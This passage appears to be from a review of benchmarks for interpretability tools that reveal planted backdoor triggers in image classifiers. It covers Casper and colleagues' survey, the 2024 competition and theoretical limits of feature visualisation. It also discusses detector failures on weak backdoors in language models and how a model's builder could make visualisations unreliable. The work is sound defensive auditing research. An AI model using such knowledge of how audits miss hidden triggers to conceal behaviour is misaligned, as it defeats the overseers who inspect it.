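Casper and colleagues preferred people to CLIP because people performed better and more consistently. One reason may be that people see the ten images side by side and can look for what they have in common, whereas CLIP processes each one separately. The researchers also tried to automate the search for a common theme, using photographs that SNAFUE had found for an ordinary network. The BLIP model captioned each photograph, and ChatGPT looked for a theme in the captions. This worked for sets of cats and children. The method missed the colours in a set of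 black and white objects, though it named the objects, and it found no theme in images with parallel bars. People were clearly better, but these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones might do much better.

Any substitute for human judgement needs checking against people first. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) did this for a related task, in which a participant picks out the image that belongs to a given neuron. It repeated an earlier human experiment by computer and compared several measures of image similarity as substitutes. Casper and colleagues tried only CLIP, but they could have used their survey answers in the same way to choose between several models.

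### Choosing from a list that contains the answer

Choosing a trigger from eight options is easier than identifying one in an audit, where no such list exists. An auditor who sees grey stripes might think of a radiator, a comb or a fence, but someone choosing among kitchen objects only has to pick the one that looks most like stripes. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a failed method look successful. They suspect this happened with TABOR, whose images were essentially noise but may have looked more like the correct option than like the others.

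FEUD's score for jellybeans may be another case. The caption described a dog in a basket with a cake, yet 27% of participants chose jellybeans, more than four standard errors above the rate expected from guessing. Perhaps the colours in the redrawn pictures suggested jellybeans. Something led people to the correct option, but the score doesn't show that anyone would have thought of jellybeans unprompted.

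The choice of wrong options can also hide a partial success. FEUD's caption for the strawberry described a partly eaten fruit, but only 17% chose the strawberry. The caption would have been little help if several options looked like fruit. If the other seven had been animals and furniture, almost everyone would probably have answered correctly from the same visualisation.

One way to measure how often people choose each option when no trigger has been planted would be to make images for the same target classes from the original clean network and ask the same questions. If 25% of people chose jellybeans for those images too, FEUD's 27% would mean very little. Szablewski and colleagues ran a similar check by having a language model guess the planted habit from ordinary samples of a model's output, before applying any tool. They left the versions where it guessed too well out of their main results.

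They also tested two of their tools without a list. A language model that didn't know the planted habit wrote a hypothesis, and a second model that did know it graded the hypothesis for relevance from 1 to 5. This is closer to an audit, but the result depends on how the second model grades answers that are nearly right.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed each entrant one guess per secret trigger, with no options to choose from. The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant, but rejected "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. Another entrant guessed "boxing gloves" for the potted plant backdoor, whose target class was "punching bag". This mistake is easy to make when a visualisation shows features of the target class, and a list of options without boxing gloves would have prevented it.

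The target classes were also public in both the survey and the secret challenge, so neither tested the earlier step of finding them. In the survey, when a trigger was class-universal, the methods that add a patch or pattern to photographs were applied to images from the correct source class. For style triggers, Casper and colleagues adjusted TABOR so that its pattern could cover the whole image. An auditor who didn't know the target or the type of trigger would have to try many more settings, and most of the resulting images would not correspond to any planted trigger.

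Casper and colleagues defend the benchmark as "a basic sanity check". With most visualisations of a network, nobody knows the right answer, so a convincing picture can be wrong without anyone noticing. Here the researchers planted the triggers themselves, so they can tell whether people have found them. Casper and colleagues add that the task requires predictions about how the network treats unfamiliar features, which a test on existing data doesn't require.

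This is a good reason to use the benchmark for comparing methods on the same triggers. It also makes poor scores informative, because if people can't identify the trigger from a method's output even when they have the target class and a list of answers, the method would probably help an auditor even less. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They say it is unclear how strongly a failure counts against a tool, since there are only twelve triggers and the survey's design may affect the results. High scores are harder to apply to an audit. Casper's "probable floor" holds only for people who choose from the same list, and planted triggers may be easier to find than ordinary flaws because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong association.

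## Which methods let people find the planted triggers

The best of the nine methods that Casper and colleagues surveyed in 2023 led people to the right trigger 47% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Scores also varied greatly from trigger to trigger. Almost everyone recognised the fork in one method's images, but almost nobody recognised it in images from a closely related method.

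The table shows the share of participants who chose the correct trigger, averaged over the four triggers of each type and over all twelve. RFLA-Perturb makes a patch by changing the activations inside an image generator, while RFLA-Gen finetunes the generator's weights.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Internal neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
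| Target logit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Internal neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target logit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier images did no better than guessing. TABOR's average is slightly higher because of the strawberry and three of the styles, but its images were essentially noise. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain TABOR's poor results, because Casper and colleagues first reproduced its published results on triggers of a few pixels. TABOR's designers had already struggled with larger and more complex triggers.

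Four methods stand out: RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and CPPN images of the target logit. Their order is much less certain than their average scores suggest. RFLA-Perturb averaged 10 points more than the CPPN images, but the standard deviation of that gap across the twelve triggers was 33 points. If we treat the triggers as a sample from a larger set, the standard error of the average gap is 33/√12, or about 10 points, so the CPPN images might well have scored higher with twelve other triggers.

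### How the method builds the image

The scores for individual triggers show where each of these four methods succeeded.

| Trigger | Target logit, CPPN | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 97% | 62% | 71% | 34% | 70% |
| Clownfish | 75% | 93% | 10% | 67% | 73% |
| Green star | 73% | 37% | 16% | 4% | 55% |
| Strawberry | 1% | 10% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
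| Jaguar | 21% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | 0% | 16% | 43% | 8% | 4% |
| Jellybeans | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Wood grain | 0% | 26% | 3% | 21% | 7% |
| Fork | 83% | 98% | 1% | 71% | 88% |
| Apple | 69% | 61% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Sandwich | 25% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Donut | 4% | 61% | 86% | 45% | 45% |

The Fourier and CPPN methods both visualise the same target logits in the same network, using the same software library. They differ mainly in how they turn a set of numbers into a picture, yet the CPPN images scored three times as high overall. With Fourier images, 12% of participants recognised the smiley emoji, 11% the green star and 10% the fork. With CPPN images, the figures were 97%, 73% and 83%. All three triggers have simple outlines, which suit a CPPN's smooth shapes. This explanation is incomplete, because the strawberry and the donut also have simple outlines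 and almost nobody recognised either of them.

Using an image generator made natural-feature triggers easier to recognise on average, but made little difference for patch triggers. The adversarial patch method and RFLA-Perturb both optimise a patch and paste it into photographs, but RFLA-Perturb adjusts a generator instead of pixels. Participants recognised patch triggers 48% of the time with the adversarial patch method and 51% with RFLA-Perturb. For natural features, the generator raised average recognition from 25% to 80%. Recognition of the apple rose from 1% to 61%, and of the sandwich from 3% to 99%. The fork gained little because 90% of participants had already recognised it in the pixel version.

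Most participants recognised the smiley emoji with both RFLA methods, even though the generator had been trained on photographs. Perhaps a rough yellow face was enough for them to pick the emoji from the options shown.

The answer options may explain part of the difference between patches and natural features. For natural features, people chose from a list of words, and any picture of a sandwich fits the word "sandwich". For patches, they had to match the visualisation to one particular picture. This makes it risky to conclude that natural features are easier to find, but it doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same type of trigger.

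SNAFUE did very well on natural features and poorly on patches, perhaps because its collection of photographs didn't contain the planted patches. When Casper and colleagues tested this by adding the four patches to the collection, SNAFUE returned the right patch among its ten images for only two of the four triggers, so the missing patches were not the only problem.

The two RFLA methods search through the same kind of generator, but they failed on different triggers. RFLA-Perturb did far better on the fork and the clownfish, and RFLA-Gen did far better on the strawberry. For the fork, RFLA-Gen produced the image resembling spaghetti that led participants to choose "bowl". Only one participant in a hundred chose "fork", well below the rate expected from guessing. A user could not have predicted from the methods themselves which one would work better for a given trigger.

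### Target logits and internal neurons

With CPPNs, images of the target logit helped people more than images of internal neurons, with averages of 37% and 24%. With the Fourier method, both averages were 12%, so neither kind of image worked and the comparison doesn't show which is better.

Most of the CPPN difference comes from four triggers. The target logit beat the internal neurons by 66 points on the smiley emoji, 54 on the green star, 44 on the fork and 22 on the apple. On the other eight triggers, the two were close or the internal neurons did slightly better. Treating the triggers as a sample, the target logit's average lead is 13 points with a standard error of about 8, so the result is suggestive, but another set of triggers could reverse it.

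Casper and colleagues attribute the weaker result to triggers being spread over several neurons and to the irrelevant features that extra neurons bring in. Suppose that two of the ten chosen neurons respond to forks and the other eight to wings, leaves and stripes. A participant then sees ten images without knowing which two are relevant. When all ten images come from the target logit, they are at least optimised for the same objective.

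Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) note that few studies have directly compared how well people understand single neurons with how well they understand features from methods such as sparse autoencoders. The 2023 survey tested only single neurons, so its result is not evidence against looking inside a network for directions or sparse features.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the software for visualising internal neurons sometimes failed and returned a plain grey image. When all ten attempts for a neuron failed, Casper and colleagues showed participants a grey image, which gave them less to work with. The doubling rule may also have chosen unhelpful neurons.

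### Style triggers

No method succeeded with style triggers. Across the nine methods, participants chose the right style 14% of the time on average, hardly more than guessing. CLIP, which Casper and colleagues tried as a substitute for people, gave "wood grain" a probability of at most 2% for every method.

TABOR's 27% looks like an exception, but its noise may only have happened to resemble the right option. Although 45% of its participants correctly chose jellybeans, only 7% of other participants did so when they saw the same TABOR images alongside those of the other eight methods. With all nine sets of images, the average for styles fell to 7.5%, about three standard errors below the rate for guessing, so something in the images was leading people to wrong answers.

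Four of the methods paste a small patch into an otherwise unchanged photograph, so they can't reproduce a texture that covers the whole picture. That probably doesn't fully explain the poor results on styles, because images of the target logit fill the picture, and the ones made with CPPNs did worst of all. The backdoors weren't weak either. Elephant skin was the most reliable of them, and nobody recognised it in the CPPN images.

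In the competition report, Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to make such triggers interpretable, or that the triggers may be too hard for untrained participants to recognise. The difference matters to an auditor because a specialist might find a texture that most people overlook, but even experienced readers can't find one that the images don't contain.

### The case for combining methods

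The images from all nine methods together scored 49%, the highest average in the survey. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore told prospective entrants that techniques with varied output might have an advantage. Casper and colleagues likewise argue for a "toolbox" instead of a single best method. Each method makes different assumptions about what an image should look like, and it is hard to predict which will suit an unknown trigger.

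The 49% is weak support for this argument because the lead over RFLA-Perturb is only 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points even for these particular triggers. Casper and colleagues say the lead is not statistically significant. The combined set did better than RFLA-Perturb on six triggers and worse on the other six. It also never beat the best single method for a given trigger. For example, 45% of people recognised the donut from the combined set, compared with 86% from RFLA-Gen alone. The unhelpful images seem to have distracted people from the helpful ones.

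A better argument for combining methods is that it avoids complete failures. Excluding the style triggers, the combined set's lowest score was 35%, on the strawberry. Each of the four best single methods had at least one patch or natural feature that no more than 10% of participants recognised. An auditor doesn't know which trigger to expect, so this reliability may matter more than a slightly higher average.

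The scores also suggest that looking at each method's images separately could work better than seeing them all at once. If participants had used the best method for each trigger, the average score would have been 72%. Three methods would have been enough for all eight patches and natural features, since at least 69% of participants recognised each of these from the CPPN images, RFLA-Perturb or RFLA-Gen. Choosing the methods this way relies on hindsight, and picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the result. But an auditor can write down a guess from each method and test the guesses. For the cicada logit, RFLA-Perturb would probably suggest a fork and RFLA-Gen a bowl. The auditor could then add forks to one set of photographs and bowls to another, and see which changes the label to "cicada". The survey's participants could not run such a test.

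### The 2024 competition

The SaTML competition, which closed on 22 March 2024, asked entrants to beat the 49% with a new method, using images or captions for the same twelve triggers. MIT CSAIL ranked RFLA-Gen2 first, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation, and declared RFLA-Gen2's result a new record. UNIST (2024), the South Korean university where the RFLA-Gen2 team worked, also reported the win.

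FEUD averaged 45%. The record-setting entry must have scored more than 49%, and the third- and fourth-place entries can't have scored more than FEUD. The last column gives the results of a separate challenge, in which entrants tried to name the four secret triggers.

| Entry | Average in the survey | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | More than 49% | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 45% | 3 of 4 |
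| TextCAVs | At most 45% | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | At most 45% | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 was the only 2024 entry to improve on the best earlier method, RFLA-Perturb. FEUD, which came second, had a lower average than RFLA-Perturb had reached a year earlier. Comparing RFLA-Gen2's result with 49% understates the improvement, since that figure came from nine methods together. However, RFLA-Gen2 compared the backdoored network with a clean one, which none of the nine methods in the 2023 survey did, so part of its advantage may come from this extra information.

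Casper and colleagues report that no entry matched or beat another on every trigger, much as in 2023. They also conclude that people can now use these tools to rediscover all the patch and natural-feature triggers. This is true if people can use a different method for each trigger, but neither FEUD nor any of the nine methods from 2023 was enough to find them all on its own.

These results are more than two years old, and the 2024 record may no longer stand. MIT CSAIL lists no later result, but its page describes a finished competition, so later researchers would have had no particular reason to report their scores there. Members of the winning team have continued to work on style triggers, the hardest part of the benchmark. In November 2024, they presented *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which adds style-transfer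 networks to an image generator. Casper's group also used style transfer to apply the style triggers, so it is a natural tool for looking for them.

### FEUD's scores, trigger by trigger

FEUD is the only 2024 entry whose individual scores are available as numbers, in the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues. FEUD's first stage resembles the adversarial patch method, so comparing its scores with that method's 2023 scores gives a rough idea of what captioning and redrawing the patch contributed.

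| Trigger | Adversarial patch, 2023 | FEUD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 26% | 82% |
| Clownfish | 54% | 92% |
| Green star | 63% | 45% |
| Strawberry | 49% | 17% |
| **Patches, average** | **48%** | **59%** |
| Jaguar | 22% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | 3% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | 33% | 27% |
| Wood grain | 14% | 5% |
| **Styles, average** | **18%** | **12.5%** |
| Fork | 90% | 85% |
| Apple | 1% | 3% |
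| Sandwich | 3% | 88% |
| Donut | 6% | 76% |
| **Natural features, average** | **25%** | **63%** |

FEUD worked about 60% of the time on objects and apparently not at all on textures, so its overall average of 45% describes neither.

FEUD scored 15 points more than the adversarial patch method overall, and the whole gain came from the smiley emoji, clownfish, sandwich and donut triggers. The captions for these four were roughly accurate. Moore and Shriver list "there are three donuts in a bag on a table" for the donut and a hamburger with lettuce and tomato for the sandwich. When a diffusion model redraws a vague patch to match such a caption, the result is easy to recognise.

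The method did worse on the strawberry, where recognition fell from 49% to 17%. The caption was vague, so the diffusion model may have lost the details that made the rough patch look like a strawberry. Recognition of the green star also fell, by 18 percentage points, even though its caption was correct. The method failed on the apple as well, but the rough patches had also failed, so recognition could not fall much.

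The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing, because different people took the two surveys and FEUD's first stage also penalises resemblance to the target class, which the adversarial patch method doesn't do. That penalty could account for some of the gain on the sandwich and the donut. To separate the effects, researchers would have to survey people on FEUD's patches before and after the diffusion model redraws them. FEUD's last two stages use ready-made captioning and image models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might raise or lower the scores.

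FEUD was designed mainly for patches, but it scored slightly higher on natural features. There were only four triggers of each type, so one bad result changes an average a lot. Without the strawberry and the apple, the averages would be 73% for patches and 83% for natural features.

### The four secret triggers

The results for the secret triggers come from the entrants' own guesses rather than a survey. MIT CSAIL allowed entrants to find these triggers "by any means necessary", so a guess could be based on the entrant's method and anything else they tried. The entrants understood their methods, could practise on the twelve public triggers, and could test an idea on the network before submitting it. They also knew that all four secret triggers were natural features, which ruled out the styles that every method had failed to reveal. But they had only one guess per trigger and no list of options.

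Entrants gave 15 correct answers out of 20. All five named the spoon, four named the chair, and three each named the carrot and the potted plant. The strength of the backdoor doesn't seem to have mattered much, since more entrants named the chair, which had the lowest attack success rate of the four (17.6%), than the potted plant, which had the highest (40%).

Three wrong guesses look like features of the target class. The entrant using SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves when the target class was "punching bag". For the carrot trigger, whose target class was "drum", the same entrant guessed a barrel and the FEUD team guessed a basket, both round containers. The SNAFUE entrant's remaining wrong guess, a white dog for the chair trigger, has no obvious connection with the target class, "salmon".

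SNAFUE revealed only one of the four secret triggers, though it scored 77% on natural features in the survey. If it had a 77% chance of revealing each secret trigger, it would reveal one or none of the four only about 4% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because the survey gave people a list of options. Only one person used SNAFUE in the challenge, and somebody else might have interpreted the same photographs differently.

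TextCAVs placed third in the survey but revealed all four secret triggers. Survey participants saw only the five concepts it ranked highest for each class, whereas someone using the method directly can keep trying new words. Natural-feature triggers are also easy to put into words because they are ordinary objects.

TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 were the only entries that named all four triggers, and the only ones that compared the suspect network with a clean one. The other three entries made seven correct guesses out of twelve. With so few guesses, this could be a coincidence, but the comparison should help because it cancels much of what both networks learned about drums and punching bags, which seems to have misled the other entrants.

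## Why a visualisation can miss a trigger or mislead its reader

Almost everyone in the survey recognised the fork in RFLA-Perturb's images, but those images came from the target class of a network known to have a backdoor. An auditor starts without knowing whether the network has a backdoor or which class it targets. Networks may also process synthetic images differently from photographs.

### Synthetic images and photographs

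Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualisation of a cat should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats, because both contain features such as paws. They tested this on Inception-V1, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using visualisations that maximise its logits. For each layer, they compared two images' activations using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the neurons by activation for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree.

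Photographs provided the scale. The upper comparison point was the average correlation between photographs of the same class, S_same, since a visualisation can hardly match a cat photograph better than another cat photograph does. The lower point was the average between photographs of different classes, S_diff. If S_vis is the average between visualisations and photographs of the same class, the score for a layer is

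(S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff).

Suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.12 between a cat photograph and a cat visualisation. The score is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1, so the visualisation resembles a cat photograph only slightly more than an aeroplane photograph does.

The real scores were about zero in roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, but the mismatch continued well into the middle of the network. Scores rose in the last third, which is only mildly reassuring because the optimiser works directly on the final logit and should push the nearby layers towards the right class whatever happens earlier.

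The evidence comes from one network, one visualisation method and ten random classes with ten pictures each. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two comparison points with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which standard networks are less accurate, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject matter therefore can't explain the result, though the visualisations may differ from the training data more than anything in NINCO does.

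Some methods try to avoid the problem. According to Casper and colleagues, Tagade and Rumbelow gave Prototype Generation weak assumptions about images so that its pictures would activate more natural paths through the network. Görgün and colleagues combine statistics of real image features with measures of which information flows through the network to the chosen neuron. Their pictures should do better on the check, partly because the method optimises for activations like those that photographs produce.

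Even a picture with a good score could mislead its reader. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but could lead a reader to mistake the neuron for a cow detector. Similarly, a perfect picture of a cicada could pass without showing the fork.

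### What the maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better optimisation can't make these pictures reliable in general. They model a neuron as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They generously assume that the optimiser finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, and that the user knows both values. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

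A user who ignores the pictures and always guesses halfway between the two activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that nobody can guarantee anything better. For every prediction method D and every function f, there is a function f′ with the same visualisation for which

max_x |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2,

where D(x) is the prediction for image x.

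The proof uses very simple functions. Suppose an image is a single number, and the optimiser finds an activation of 0 at x = 0.2 and of 1 at x = 0.8. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. Another rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't even tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum, which is the second theorem. If x = 0.5 stands for a photograph of a fork and x = 0.8 for one of a cicada, the first function behaves like a clean network and the second, which also responds to the fork, behaves like a backdoored one, but the same picture of a cicada maximises both.

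Extra knowledge about f helps little. The first theorem holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only increase. For convex functions, the worst error is still at least a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how quickly f can change helps only if the limit is small. Geirhos and colleagues could guarantee exact predictions only for constants and for straight lines in one variable.

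These are worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces such functions. They also cite experiments by Borowski and colleagues in which people used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would strongly activate a neuron. The theorems are consistent with this finding, but a user can't work out from them which neurons' visualisations will lead to wrong predictions. Among the 84 neurons for which Geirhos and colleagues had human scores, people did somewhat better on those where the optimiser's first steps followed a straighter path, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the amount of turning and the score. Another measure of straightness had no relationship with the scores, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

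A worst-case theorem may be too pessimistic for most uses of visualisation. It is more relevant to backdoors, because an attacker chooses an input on which the network behaves differently than it does on other inputs.

### Testing a candidate on photographs

The theorems concern predictions made from the visualisation alone, but an auditor with a candidate trigger can test it on the network. If adding forks to photographs of wallets changes many of the labels to "cicada", the network associates forks with cicadas, however unnaturally it processed the visualisation that suggested the test. This doesn't show that anyone planted the association. Testing candidates this way fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it. Unnatural processing can still hide a trigger or lead the auditor to waste time on a bad candidate.

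The test can mislead if the auditor counts a few successes as proof. In Casper and colleagues' test of SNAFUE on clothing and traffic-related objects, only one natural picture worked reliably, but 54% of the pictures worked on at least one image. For 87 of the 100 pairs of classes, at least one picture worked at least once. An auditor who tried each candidate on many photographs and reported only the successes could wrongly confirm many triggers that hardly ever work.

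Testing too few photographs can cause the opposite mistake, missing a real trigger. The fork backdoor works on 30.8% of triggered images, so if the results are independent, five photographs with forks would all fail to produce the "cicada" label about 16% of the time (0.692⁵). With ten photographs, this falls to 2.5%. The secret chair trigger works only 17.6% of the time, so even ten photographs would all fail about 14% of the time.

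### The size of the search

Casper and colleagues made 100 images for each trigger, already knowing the target class and, where needed, the source class. Making 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 100,000 optimisations. Covering all 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target classes the same way would take nearly 100 million.

Casper and colleagues used 64 batches of 32 pasted copies, or 2,048 images, to make one synthetic patch for SNAFUE. At an assumed speed of 2,000 images a second, a processor would take about a second per patch. The auditor would need about 28 hours for 100,000 patches, but more than three years for all the pairs. More processors would shorten these times.

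Someone also has to look at the results. At ten seconds for each set of ten images, reviewing the 1,000 target classes would take less than three hours, but reviewing the 999,000 pairs would take 2,775 hours, or about 350 eight-hour days. Most of these sets would show odd shapes even without a trigger, and the reader would have to decide for each one whether to test it.

Automatic searches have the same problem. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI round on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. The time limit was ten minutes per network, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first selects a few pairs of classes that seem likely to be involved in the backdoor, then focuses on the parts of the picture where the network's confidence in the target class is rising.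 Its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods.

A shortcut like this works only if the first step keeps the right pair. The patches that ODSCAN recovers can also be hard to judge. Some backdoors respond reliably only to an exact pattern, so an approximate copy may work just 50% to 70% of the time. A patch that nobody planted can also work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore uses the confidence of individual detections as well as the success rate.

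### Textures without a shape

Casper and colleagues applied the style triggers with a standard algorithm that describes a texture by how strongly pairs of features occur together, summed over all positions in the image. Rearranging the features leaves these sums unchanged, so many different pictures can share the same texture, such as elephant skin. A search could in principle succeed by finding any of these pictures, but a search for a small patch would miss them.

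The competition report doesn't establish whether the tools fail on these triggers or untrained people can't recognise them. Difficulty in naming a texture can't be the main reason for the poor results, because participants chose from reference pictures. CLIP also did badly, and its task didn't require naming the texture either.

The content of the images also suggests that the tools were at fault. FEUD's captions for the styles mostly described ordinary objects and animals. The caption for wood grain mentioned birds on a tree branch. The branch might be a faint trace of the wood, but it might equally come from the target class, the capuchin, which is a monkey that lives in trees.

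People might miss these textures even in a good visualisation. A simple control would be to apply the real trigger to ordinary photographs and ask people the same question. If most chose the right picture, the failure would be due to the tools. None of the ten surveys included this control.

Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE can detect backdoors triggered by image style transformations, which suggests that the networks contain usable evidence of these triggers. Turning that evidence into something a person can recognise appears to be harder. When a visualisation misses such a trigger, the tool seems to be the main reason, though the evidence for this comes from only four textures.

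### Weaker associations

Ordinary faults are probably weaker than planted associations, and Casper and colleagues add that some may not resemble backdoors at all.

In the SNAFUE test on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, some natural picture worked at least once for all but one pair, but the best picture worked on at least half of the images for only 963 pairs. Nearly every pair therefore had an ordinary weakness, but most of these weaknesses were unreliable. By comparison, each of the benchmark's four planted patches worked more than 90% of the time.

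A trigger with a low success rate on photographs may still be strongly associated with its target class. A fork in a photograph may be small or half hidden by food, whereas an optimiser can make one as large and clear as the method allows. This could explain the apparent exception of the natural-feature triggers, which people often recognised despite their low success rates.

Reese and colleagues tested how well detectors find weaker backdoors. Both of their tests used language models and covered the programme's detectors in general rather than visualisation methods. The first used question-answering models. In the original round, every backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while the weaker models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. They ran every detector that the teams had submitted by March 2024 on these weaker models, and the median fall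 in AUC was less than 0.05.

The second test went less well. It used 12 larger language models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, the minimum for the original round. Four teams' best detectors had achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The exact figures are uncertain with only 12 models, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee good results on weaker ones.

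Even the milder result concerns detection only, so it doesn't show that a visualisation would reveal a weak trigger.

A model's builder can also deliberately make its visualisations unreliable, and Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to depend on them.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search, and s the probability that the search would reveal the trigger if there were one. Assuming that a clean network never produces a convincing trigger, the probability of a backdoor after a failed search is

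p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that a network has a backdoor is 50%, and the probability s that a search would find the trigger of a backdoored network is 80%. A failed search then lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 17%. Now suppose the search would find 80% of triggers that are objects but none that are textures, and the two kinds are equally likely. Then s is only 40%, and the probability of a backdoor after a failed search is 37.5%. If the trigger is certain to be a texture, s is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

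Nobody knows the success rate s for a real audit, and the benchmark gives only a rough idea of it. Two competition entries named all four secret triggers, but a method with a true success rate of 47% would also name all four about one time in twenty. The contestants knew much more than an auditor would, so s is probably lower in an audit.

An auditor could measure s more directly by planting known triggers in copies of the suspect network and asking a colleague who doesn't know the triggers to search for them. If the colleague found 18 of 20 planted emojis, a failed search of the original network would be good evidence against a similar emoji. It would be weaker evidence against an emoji planted by another training method, because the method can affect how visible a planted behaviour is, as Szablewski and colleagues found in language models. It would be no evidence against elephant skin or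 a slight warp of the whole image. The auditor could report which kinds of trigger the search would probably have found, but not that the network is clean.
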